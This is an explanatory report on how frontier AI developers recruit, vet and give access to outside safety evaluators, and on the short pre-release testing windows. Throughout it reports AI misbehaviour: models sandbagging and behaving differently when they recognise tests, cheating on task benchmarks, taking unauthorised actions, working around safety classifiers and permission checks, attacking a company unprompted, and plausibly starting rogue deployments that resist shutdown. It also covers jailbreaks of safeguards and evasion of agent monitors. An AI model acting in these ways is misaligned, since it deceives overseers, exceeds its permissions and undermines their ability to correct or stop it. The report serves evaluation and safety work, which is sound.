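# Recruiting, vetting and giving access to outside evaluators of frontier AI models when time is short

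## Who the outside evaluators are and what must happen before they can test

External evaluators are people or organisations outside an AI company that test its models or review the safety practices around them. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, already run their own tests. Some measure what a model can do, especially in hacking and biology, and others look for unwanted behaviour, such as lying or taking on tasks that nobody assigned. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes a cycle in which the developer tests, fixes and retests a model before deciding on a release. An evaluation is called pre-deployment if it takes place before the public can use the model.

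### What outsiders add

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, divides outside evaluators' contribution into confirmation, robustness and supplementation in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Confirmation means checking the developer's own tests. An evaluator might rerun a test whose result fell just short of a danger threshold, or ask whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only the ability to solve puzzles. Robustness means testing with the evaluator's own methods instead of the developer's, which may include trying to break through the safeguards. Supplementation means providing extra expertise or staff, for instance in a specialised or classified field where the developer lacks the data.

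These are mostly services to the developer, and the Forum adds that they complement internal safety work rather than replace it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) focuses instead on what users, insurers and policymakers need. They cannot judge a developer's safety claims from public information, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They also have reason to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. An outside evaluator who sees the confidential evidence and publishes a conclusion gives them something to rely on. Serving the developer and informing these groups can conflict when an evaluator finds something the developer would rather keep private.

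A good test result is weak evidence of how a model will behave outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to get results that apply much beyond the test's specific settings. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass.

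### The kinds of evaluator

Some evaluators are individual experts in a field such as virology. OpenAI invited a panel of them to try their own biological scenarios from start to finish for ChatGPT Agent and GPT‑5, according to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The panel used a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, in which people look for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail or cause harm.

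Nonprofit research groups bring test suites and staff who specialise in running them. The best-known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Its work includes estimating the longest tasks a model can complete by itself, measured by how long they would take a person.

Commercial firms have become outside evaluators more recently. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to test its models and their safeguards and to assess the models' alignment, meaning whether they act as people intend. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists knowledge of how businesses use AI among the things the firm brings.

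Some outside evaluators are government institutes. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI works with both. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the US government, with CAISI leading the evaluations, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

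Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the whole field consists of only a few dozen organisations worldwide.

### What an evaluator gets to see

How much an evaluator can learn depends first on which version of the model it receives. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Outside evaluators who test before release often work on an early checkpoint, and the developer may keep improving the model after they finish.

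Test results also depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through better prompts, software tools, more computing power or further training. A poor score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that the evaluator did not find the way to get it to. Refusals create the same doubt, because a model that declines to explain how to culture a virus may still know how. This is why the biology panel needed a helpful-only model. OpenAI likewise let organisations in cybersecurity and biology test GPT‑5 with and without its safety measures.

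Access also varies in depth. An evaluator with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, which is enough to test, for example, whether rephrasing a request gets around the model's refusals.

Grey-box access lets evaluators see some of a model's internals. Several organisations that tested GPT‑5 could read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. According to OpenAI, this let them identify cases of sandbagging, in which a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. The final answers alone might not have revealed these cases.

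White-box access covers a model's full internals, including its weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. An evaluator who has the weights and can afford the computing can retrain the model to see what a malicious user could make of it. OpenAI ran such an experiment itself on gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released to the public. It asked outsiders to review the method and results rather than repeat the work, because few organisations outside the major AI developers have the infrastructure or skill to do so.

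### Testing a model and auditing a company

Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to mean an examination of the company as well as its models. A third party with deep and secure access to non-public information verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. They want this wider view because a model can pass its tests while the company protects the weights poorly or has problems with another model it uses only internally.

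They also grade audits on four levels of assurance. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels, and could rule out material deception by the company at the highest. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now and place the best current practice at the first level.

A company review relies on evidence quite different from test scores. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the company supplied internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. METR also drew on its own earlier measurements of Anthropic's Claude models, so the same organisation may well both review companies and test models. Embedded evaluators are best placed to combine the two, because they are external evaluators who work inside the developer with access to its internal systems, staff and documents.

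### From informal pilots to public pledges

The first outside tests fell well short of an audit. In 2023 OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR, early access to several versions of GPT‑4. The team could not fine-tune the model (train it further for specific tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI released, which handled longer inputs and solved problems better. METR later described this work, and its tests of Claude, as informal pilots or research collaborations. It had signed non-disclosure agreements and was neither entitled nor required to report its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally committed to considering the results in a release decision. In 2024 critics complained that developers had hardly used outside evaluators since. They could find only one recent case of early access for a specialist evaluator, in which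 Google DeepMind had given the UK institute minimal access to a model. The complaint was slightly overstated, because Google had also let a small set of outside groups work for some weeks on a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government early access to their models for a voluntary 30-day review, down from 90 days in an earlier version (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026). That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), cited the attack and committed his company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its training processes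 as well as its finished models. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the pledge on 12 September. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. On 29 September executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun their first embedded arrangements, though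 Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's pilot does not meet Altman's pledge.

### The steps in order, and who decides

Developers and evaluators have no standard procedure for working together. An engagement nevertheless has to get through much the same steps each time.

1. Define the question. Someone has to state what the work should settle, for example whether a model could take a novice materially closer to making a pathogen. The developer usually decides, since by the Frontier Model Forum's account developers choose when to bring outsiders in and how deep the work goes. In open-ended testing the developer agrees on a risk area and the evaluator works out its own claim.

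2. Find people. Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers, which experts regard as a problem for independence, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. A government institute chooses its own staff.

3. Check competence. The developer, or whoever is hiring, starts from a competency record: degrees, certificates, experience, publications, past findings and test scores. It can add a work sample, in which the candidate does a small piece of the actual job, or a proficiency test on material whose correct answer the organiser already knows. Accreditation would hand this decision to an authorised body that formally recognises competent organisations. Brundage and colleagues propose such a scheme for frontier AI auditors.

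4. Check trustworthiness. The developer must satisfy itself that the evaluator will protect secrets and will not misuse a dangerous model. The public needs to know something else, namely that the evaluator is free to report bad news. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts part of this in its condition that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

5. Agree terms. Both sides negotiate the contract, though not as equals: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". The contract usually covers confidentiality and payment. It may also give the developer a redaction right, the right to have certain information removed from the evaluator's report, and it may set a cooling-off period, during which the evaluator may not take work with the company or its competitors.

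6. Open access. The developer decides. OpenAI by default provides models that it intends for the public, and goes deeper when the evaluation needs it. Under staged access the developer opens its systems step by step, each step after the checks that its risk requires.

7. Test. Here the evaluator has the most say. It chooses methods and interprets results, within whatever access and time the developer has allowed.

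8. Review and publish. OpenAI reviews and approves publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Its published contract excerpts count the evaluator's own work product as confidential if it came from an unreleased model. Amodei has said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", but Reuters reported in October 2026 that both companies had sought significant control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

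The developer also decides whether to release the model after the evaluators report their findings. No law requires outside evaluation, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it to large developers, according to NPR. An evaluator who dislikes the terms therefore has little leverage beyond refusing the work or publishing an account of the conditions.

A developer can do much of this work, including finding evaluators, vetting them and signing contracts, months before there is a checkpoint to test. If it waits until the model is ready, the evaluators will have less time for testing.

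## How long evaluators get and what a short window misses

Judging by the public record, outside evaluators usually get between a few days and three weeks with a frontier model before its release. Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the stated periods, mostly from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. Chen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research, spot-checked and corrected the results, and advises readers to check the original sources.

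Chen's list runs to April 2026. A report by SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, gives the same dates for GPT‑5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively, gives METR's period of access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the UK AI Security Institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers to state the longest period of continuous access they had given any outside evaluator.

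| Model and release | Evaluator | Known period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" | Chen |
| GPT‑4o, May 2024 | Red teamers | About 2.5 months before launch (inferred) | Chen |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | Chen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Chen |
| GPT‑4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | Chen |
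| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Chen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | Chen |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Unnamed | More than 3 weeks, at most 5 | Future of Life Institute |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Unnamed | More than 5 weeks | Future of Life Institute |
| GPT‑5, August 2025 | METR | Access 4 weeks before release, 3 weeks of work | Chen |
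| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute; Apollo Research, which tests for deceptive behaviour | Less than 1 week each | Chen |
| GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week, with at least 2–3 days of red teaming | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Chen |
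| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | Chen |
| GPT‑5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | None before release | Ticong |

Some of these figures count days of access and others count days of work. Chen warns that an evaluator who gets a model seven days before launch does not necessarily have seven days to test it. METR wrote that it worked on o3 and o4-mini "over only three weeks", while OpenAI's system card gave the period as 15 days. The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days.

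Nobody published how long outside testing lasted for many other models. METR (2026), for example, lists what OpenAI provided for its evaluation of GPT‑5.6 Sol in June but not how long METR had access. The undisclosed periods may be longer or shorter than the known ones, so the known ones do not give an industry average.

The long periods for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 rest largely on the companies' own survey answers, which are weaker evidence than dates from an evaluator's own report, and neither company named its evaluators. In an earlier Future of Life Institute survey, which OpenAI answered with reference to o3, xAI reported no independent testing before release. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, reported more than three weeks of access in that survey but described sharing its model with outside organisations as a plan.

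The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives a longer period than most evaluators have had. Its Appendix 3.4, as Chen quotes it, calls at least 20 business days (four working weeks) "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". The word "most" allows for shorter tests, so the period is a norm rather than a strict minimum. Developers who sign the Code also commit to giving independent external evaluators adequate time, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. They may go without such evaluators if the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or if they cannot find any after reasonable efforts. AEF‑1, a 2025 evaluation standard, also describes 20 business days as often necessary for substantially new systems.

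METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and the UK institute had three working days with Opus 4.6, both well short of 20 business days. Among the cases with exact dates, GPT‑5 comes closest to that length. METR received its first GPT‑5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before the release on 7 August, but it had to share preliminary results by 1 August.

### Why the windows are short

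A checkpoint that resembles the final product exists only shortly before launch. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. An earlier start would have given Apollo more time, but with a model less like the released version.

Delaying the release instead is expensive. A company that holds back a finished model for four weeks loses four weeks of sales, and a competitor may launch first. Releases also come so close together that full-length tests would overlap. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September. Twenty business days of testing before that date would have had to start in August, before Mythos 5.1 was out.

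Outside testing also takes up the developer's staff time. For GPT‑5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its agent software and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic answered a questionnaire, supplied scores on 212 benchmarks and made an employee available for an interview. The people who can do this work are probably also busy with the launch. Even with good preparation, someone has to fix access problems and explain odd results during the test.

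Evaluators are short of people as well as time. During SecureBio's eight days with GPT‑5.5, three experts with doctorates probed the model by hand in open-ended conversations. They spent about 22 hours on this in total, less than one working day each. More days of access would help such a team only if its experts were free to use them.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation takes time because the evaluator has to find out whether the model failed for lack of skill or because of a problem with the setup. SecureBio saw GPT‑5.5 reason well about biology and then lose points through simple mistakes such as wrong indentation in a Python script. On ABLE, a set of nine tasks in designing proteins that could have harmful uses, the model refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining attempts. SecureBio's experts found that rephrasing a request could weaken the refusals, but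 they did not systematically test how much. A more patient user might therefore get more help from the model than SecureBio did.

Evaluators need time to try more than one configuration because a single setting can change a result substantially. In LinuxArena, a model tries to complete a covert side task while another model monitors it. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts with extended reasoning switched off and 13.9% with it switched on. An evaluator who had time to test only with reasoning on would have underestimated the success rate by more than a third. The comparison does not measure how fast scores rise with extra days or computing power, which would require testing the same model repeatedly with different amounts of each.

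Some evaluators decline to draw a conclusion when the window is short. Apollo expected the experiments it needed for Opus 4.6 to take significant time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment.

Other evaluators rely on information from the developer. METR called its work on Mythos 5.1 a preliminary assessment of whether the model could automate AI research, and based it primarily on what Anthropic had told it and on background knowledge of earlier models. It ran only a few tests itself, including an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This is a useful second opinion from experts, but it would not reveal an error in the benchmark scores Anthropic supplied unless METR's few tests happened to contradict them.

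### A checkpoint that differs from the released model

SecureBio's access to GPT‑5.5 ended on 9 April 2026, two weeks before the date on OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). It had tested two pre-release checkpoints with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off. This helped it see what the model itself could do, but SecureBio said it could not draw a clear conclusion about how accurately the deployed product would refuse harmful requests. METR had a similar difficulty with GPT‑4.5 because it saw only an earlier checkpoint. But evaluators can get access to the finished model late in the process, as METR did when OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint of GPT‑5.6 Sol.

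Safeguards can change even later than the model, and this led to a dispute over GPT‑5.5 in April 2026. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works across many different requests. It produced prohibited content for every malicious hacking query OpenAI provided, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration issue prevented the institute from verifying the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

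OpenAI released the model to the public anyway. It said its own campaigns with external red teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks for hacking. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this, and that no company should decide alone whether to release a model this capable. The newsletter accepted that the new safeguards might well hold, and that OpenAI also monitors users and can ban accounts.

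The jailbreak is weak evidence about the released product, since OpenAI changed the safeguards after seeing it. The lack of a retest is a more serious problem. OpenAI (2026) had collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, but that is no substitute for an expert attempt to break the product. A developer that expects to make repairs after an outside test needs to reserve time for the evaluator to test those too. Here a few days might have been informative, given that the first successful attack took six hours, though failure to find another attack in that time would not have proved that none existed.

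### Too few runs

A short window also limits how many times an evaluator can run a test, and therefore how rare a failure the test can detect. If a model fails in a fraction p of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. After n runs with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, since any higher rate would make that result even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p gives roughly p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

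An evaluator who can keep 20 eight-hour runs going in parallel around the clock can complete 60 runs a day.

- In 3 days the evaluator completes 180 runs. If none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/180, or about 1.7%.
- In 15 days the evaluator completes 900 runs, and the bound falls to 3/900, or about 0.33%.

Frequent failures show up even in a short test. In cyber tests by the UK institute, AI agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, most of them with Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1. At that rate of roughly 8%, an evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case within about 35 runs, which is less than a day's work in the example.

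Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, or 500 days at 60 runs a day. Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal use of Mythos 5.1 caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That rate is not directly comparable with a rate per run, because a completion is a single output and a long run contains many. But an outside evaluator with a few hundred runs could easily miss behaviour that a developer sees when its whole workforce uses the model.

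More computing power can make up for some of the missing time. With 100 runs in parallel, the evaluator would reach 900 in three days. This depends on the developer, because outside evaluators often face limits on how many requests they can send. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that they still limited evaluators' requests, but set the limits higher than for ordinary customers.

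Evaluators may also have to discard runs. When METR measured GPT‑5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden methods. METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate became 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regarded none of these estimates as robust. It relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far ahead of others. Designing new tasks without opportunities to cheat would have taken more time.

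### When the bound does not hold

The 3/n rule applies only to situations like those in the test. An evaluator who runs ten tasks 90 times each gets 900 results, but learns little from them about the thousands of other things users will ask for. The UK institute's tests of Mythos 5 were more permissive than normal use, because it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developer's safeguards against hacking. The institute said this setup did not reflect commercial use, so the 8% does not predict what customers would see.

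Malicious users are another exception. They search for one method that works and then use it repeatedly, so an evaluator can learn little about them from the average failure rate on ordinary requests. GPT‑5.5 might have refused every request in a long series of ordinary hacking requests before the UK experts found their jailbreak.

If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, 900 clean runs put a bound only on its failure rate under test, not in real use. Adding runs does not help, because they are tests too. Recent models show signs of recognising tests. METR observed GPT‑5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 could often tell an evaluation from real deployment even when it did not mention this in its reasoning. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the same model, thought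 that such awareness might have weakened the company's alignment results. It still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, partly for reasons that did not depend on those results.

METR took some reassurance from OpenAI having detected and reported GPT‑5.6 Sol's misbehaviour. If a later model seemed to misbehave less often, it might actually be behaving better, or it might just be better at avoiding detection. METR considers it impossible to tell which in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

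### Testing on a calendar

An evaluator can avoid the rush before a launch by assessing the company at fixed intervals. METR tried this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR assessed whether the AI agents these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

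All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was going. METR combined this with tests it ran itself, which included four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenges. A METR researcher also spent some weeks inside Anthropic trying to disable or fool the software that monitors the company's agents. An Anthropic employee had initiated that exercise separately, but METR used the findings in its report.

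The assessment covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR published the report on 19 May, about nine weeks after that window closed, a delay that would be hard to fit in before a product launch. Before publishing, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public information it could disclose. They received a draft of the public report one week before the planned publication date. They had no right to approve it, though METR made small changes for accuracy or to add information. Each company could have left the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its information.

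METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against attempts to shut them down. In its *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, METR argued that the breadth of the work had let it limit the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It considers periodic assessments of a company much more promising for misalignment than assessments of a single model at its public release. METR is judging its own project, but a test before public release can come too late for risks from agents working inside the company. OpenAI's outside safety tests of GPT‑5, for instance, finished only after broad internal deployment, according to the Future of Life Institute.

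Assessments on a fixed schedule can also miss new models. GPT‑5.5 came out after METR's assessment window had closed but before METR published its report, so METR could not determine in the report whether that model's safeguards worked. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months, so its findings would soon be out of date. Developers still need someone to test the final model and its safeguards before release, especially where the public could misuse it. METR has continued to do both scheduled assessments and evaluations of individual models. Its second risk assessment exercise covers August to October 2026, and its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 appeared partway through that period.

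## Finding and recruiting evaluators

A recruiter first turns the risk question into a list of skills. The developer's own staff usually start this work, because they see the model's early test results before anyone outside does. At OpenAI, according to *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), staff begin with threat modelling, which means working out who might cause harm with the model and how. Ideally they then attach a question to each area they want tested: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The answers determine whom to look for. For GPT‑4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously or seek power. For its image generator DALL‑E 3, experience with misinformation and bias mattered more.

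### A biology evaluation as an example

Testing whether a model could take a novice materially closer to making a pathogen requires laboratory virologists to judge the model's answers, because a protocol can read well and still fail in the lab. The evaluators' expertise has to match the task fairly closely. A microbiologist who has only worked with bacteria may not notice an error in instructions for growing a virus.

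The evaluation also needs a test designer. Virologists can judge whether an answer is correct, but the evaluation has to measure how much the model adds to what a novice could already do with a search engine. The designer therefore has to set up a comparison group without the model and define success before the results come in. Scorers should not know which group an answer came from.

An evaluation team also needs a specialist in elicitation. A virologist working alone might have mistaken GPT‑5.5's coding errors and refusals in SecureBio's tests for a lack of biological knowledge. An engineer can fix a faulty script, give the model better tools or ask the developer for a version that refuses less.

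A small team might therefore consist of two virologists who score answers separately, a test designer and an engineer. Occasionally one person covers two of these roles. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor who works on AI and drug design, connected GPT‑4 to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers when he tested it before its release (Murgia, 2023, *OpenAI's red team*, Financial Times). The model suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and found a place to make it. A chemist who only typed questions into a chat window would probably have missed the danger from the added tools.

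People who have both expertise in a field such as biosecurity and experience of testing AI models are rare, and OpenAI does not seem to count on finding them. Its job advertisement *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, which was online in June 2026, asked for at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, but listed experience of testing AI models only as a bonus. The specialist would write evaluation questions and success criteria, and identify outside experts to bring in.

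### Where to look

Once a recruiter has the list of skills, they can advertise an open call, draw on a standing roster or approach people by referral. They can also contract with an evaluation organisation, borrow staff from a government body (secondment), hire specialists by the hour through a commercial platform, or offer a bounty for useful work.

OpenAI has used several of these channels. It set up a roster, the Red Teaming Network, in 2023 and invited proposals from safety researchers in December 2024. For its biology bounty, which rewards outsiders for getting past a model's safeguards, OpenAI reviews applications and invites "known experts". METR's *Updates* include a December 2023 bounty for ideas, detailed specifications and tested versions of hard tasks for AI agents.

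Few organisations publish how long recruitment took or what it cost, so most of the table's entries on speed, cost and bias are judgements about how each channel works. Secondment and expert platforms in particular have no clear public example in frontier-model testing.

| Channel | Speed | Reach | Cost | Typical selection bias | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | Weeks to months | Wide | Staff time to read applications | People who follow the developer's news and have time to apply | OpenAI's early-access call, 2024 |
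| Standing roster | Days, if members are free | Only those admitted earlier | Upkeep, plus pay per project | Skills that seemed important when the roster opened | OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, 2023 |
| Referral or direct invitation | Days | Narrow | Mostly the experts' fees | Acquaintances of people already in the field | OpenAI's invitations to its biology bounty |
| Contract with an evaluation organisation | Days under an existing contract, otherwise weeks or months | The organisation's own staff and contacts | High | The organisation's established methods and interests | Anthropic's choice of Faculty, 2026 |
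| Government secondment | Probably months | Public servants, including some with clearance for secret material | A salary, often shared | Citizens of one country with public-sector careers | No clear case |
| Paid expert platform | Days | Wide within the professions on offer | Hourly fees plus commission | Freelancers with easily listed credentials | No clear case |
| Bounty or competition | Weeks, with no guaranteed result | Very wide | Prizes plus expert review | People who can afford to work without certain pay | METR's task bounty, 2023 |

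The quick channels work only if someone has already built the roster, signed the contract or got to know the experts. A recruiter starting from nothing two weeks before a launch has few options besides referral or a platform. For the biology evaluation, a recruiter could combine channels by inviting virologists directly and contracting with an organisation that already has test designers and engineers.

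Most bounty participants earn nothing, but bounties still use up the time of scarce experts. At OpenAI, a specialist must assess the severity, impact and novelty of eligible biology submissions before the company makes an award.

A contract can also cost far more than the evaluators' time. EquiStamp, a commercial evaluation company, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, ten tasks with one flaw each would cost $500,000 to $1 million before any testing.

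### OpenAI's open calls, 2023–2025

OpenAI chose its GPT‑4 testers for that project alone. The *GPT-4 System Card* reports that there were more than 50 experts. Murgia reported that each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and that most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If all 50 worked on these terms, they spent 500 to 2,000 hours in total, at most about one person's working year, and earned between $50,000 and $200,000.

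OpenAI set up the Red Teaming Network so that it would not need a new selection process before every major release. It asked for experts in 26 fields, from chemistry and cybersecurity to anthropology, law and child safety. Applicants had to have demonstrated expertise in a relevant field, an interest in AI safety and no conflicts of interest, but they did not need technical ability or prior experience with AI systems. OpenAI also looked for people from varied backgrounds and regions who spoke more than one language.

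Members agreed their time commitment individually, and OpenAI said that as little as five hours a year would be valuable. It promised to pay members for time spent on projects but did not state a rate. Joining did not guarantee work, because OpenAI selected members for each project according to fit, and it planned to "emphasize new perspectives" in later projects. Members could also discuss red-teaming methods and findings with each other between projects.

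All work took place under a non-disclosure agreement. Members could still publish their own research, but OpenAI warned that their red-teaming work might stay confidential indefinitely. This probably made the network less attractive to academics, who need publications for their careers.

Applications closed on 1 December 2023. OpenAI aimed to answer applicants by the end of that year and said it might reopen the call, but its page still showed applications as closed in November 2026. OpenAI apparently used the roster, since its 2024 *GPT-4o System Card* lists the red teamers' fields of expertise in the same order as the call. The testers reported these fields themselves, so it is unclear how much OpenAI checked them.

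The network suited OpenAI's need for many different perspectives better than its need for deep tests. In five hours, a lawyer can try familiar questions on a new model and notice bad answers, but that is too little time to learn new software, design an experiment and repeat it.

In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety and security researchers to propose their own work on its next models in *Early access for safety testing*. They could build new evaluations or develop controlled demonstrations of serious harm, preferably in scenarios that widely used models could not yet carry out. OpenAI's examples included a comparison of AI agents with human experts at AI research and a set of tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals.

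The second call therefore favoured people who already knew how to test models, while the network had recruited people for their knowledge of other subjects. Applicants also supplied their own questions, so OpenAI did not have to write them. But the company said the programme did not replace its formal safety testing or red teaming. Applications closed on 10 January 2025.

### Recruitment in 2026

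The work has since changed, and an evaluator could no longer do much in five hours a year. In October 2026 METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. An outsider doing this has to understand the company's software and be free for weeks at a time.

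In its August 2026 job posting, *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, METR sought investigators to spend up to several weeks inside a developer, probably with one to four colleagues, finding out what went wrong when AI agents misbehaved. These incidents can involve tens of thousands of actions. Candidates needed to have investigated severe security incidents from start to finish and to understand how developers train and run frontier models. METR also valued experience in law enforcement or transport accident investigation, which would bring in people from outside the AI field.

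METR says in *Member of Technical Staff, Research* that it evaluates candidates for the research post "primarily through work tests". According to METR's *Careers*, the process may also include interviews and an in-person trial of about two days, and METR normally pays for both tests and trials. Paying makes it easier for people with jobs or little money to take part. Such a process would be hard to complete in a week between the arrival of a checkpoint and the model's release, so an organisation has to hire well before a developer asks for an evaluation.

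METR also hired some of its strongest infrastructure contractors full-time in the first half of 2026. It has recruited through the website of 3Blue1Brown, a popular maths channel, where it challenged visitors to speed up a piece of code for graphics chips, or to cheat their way to a high score without an AI reviewer noticing. The challenge reaches people who have never thought of working in AI safety, and tests whether they can think like a misbehaving model.

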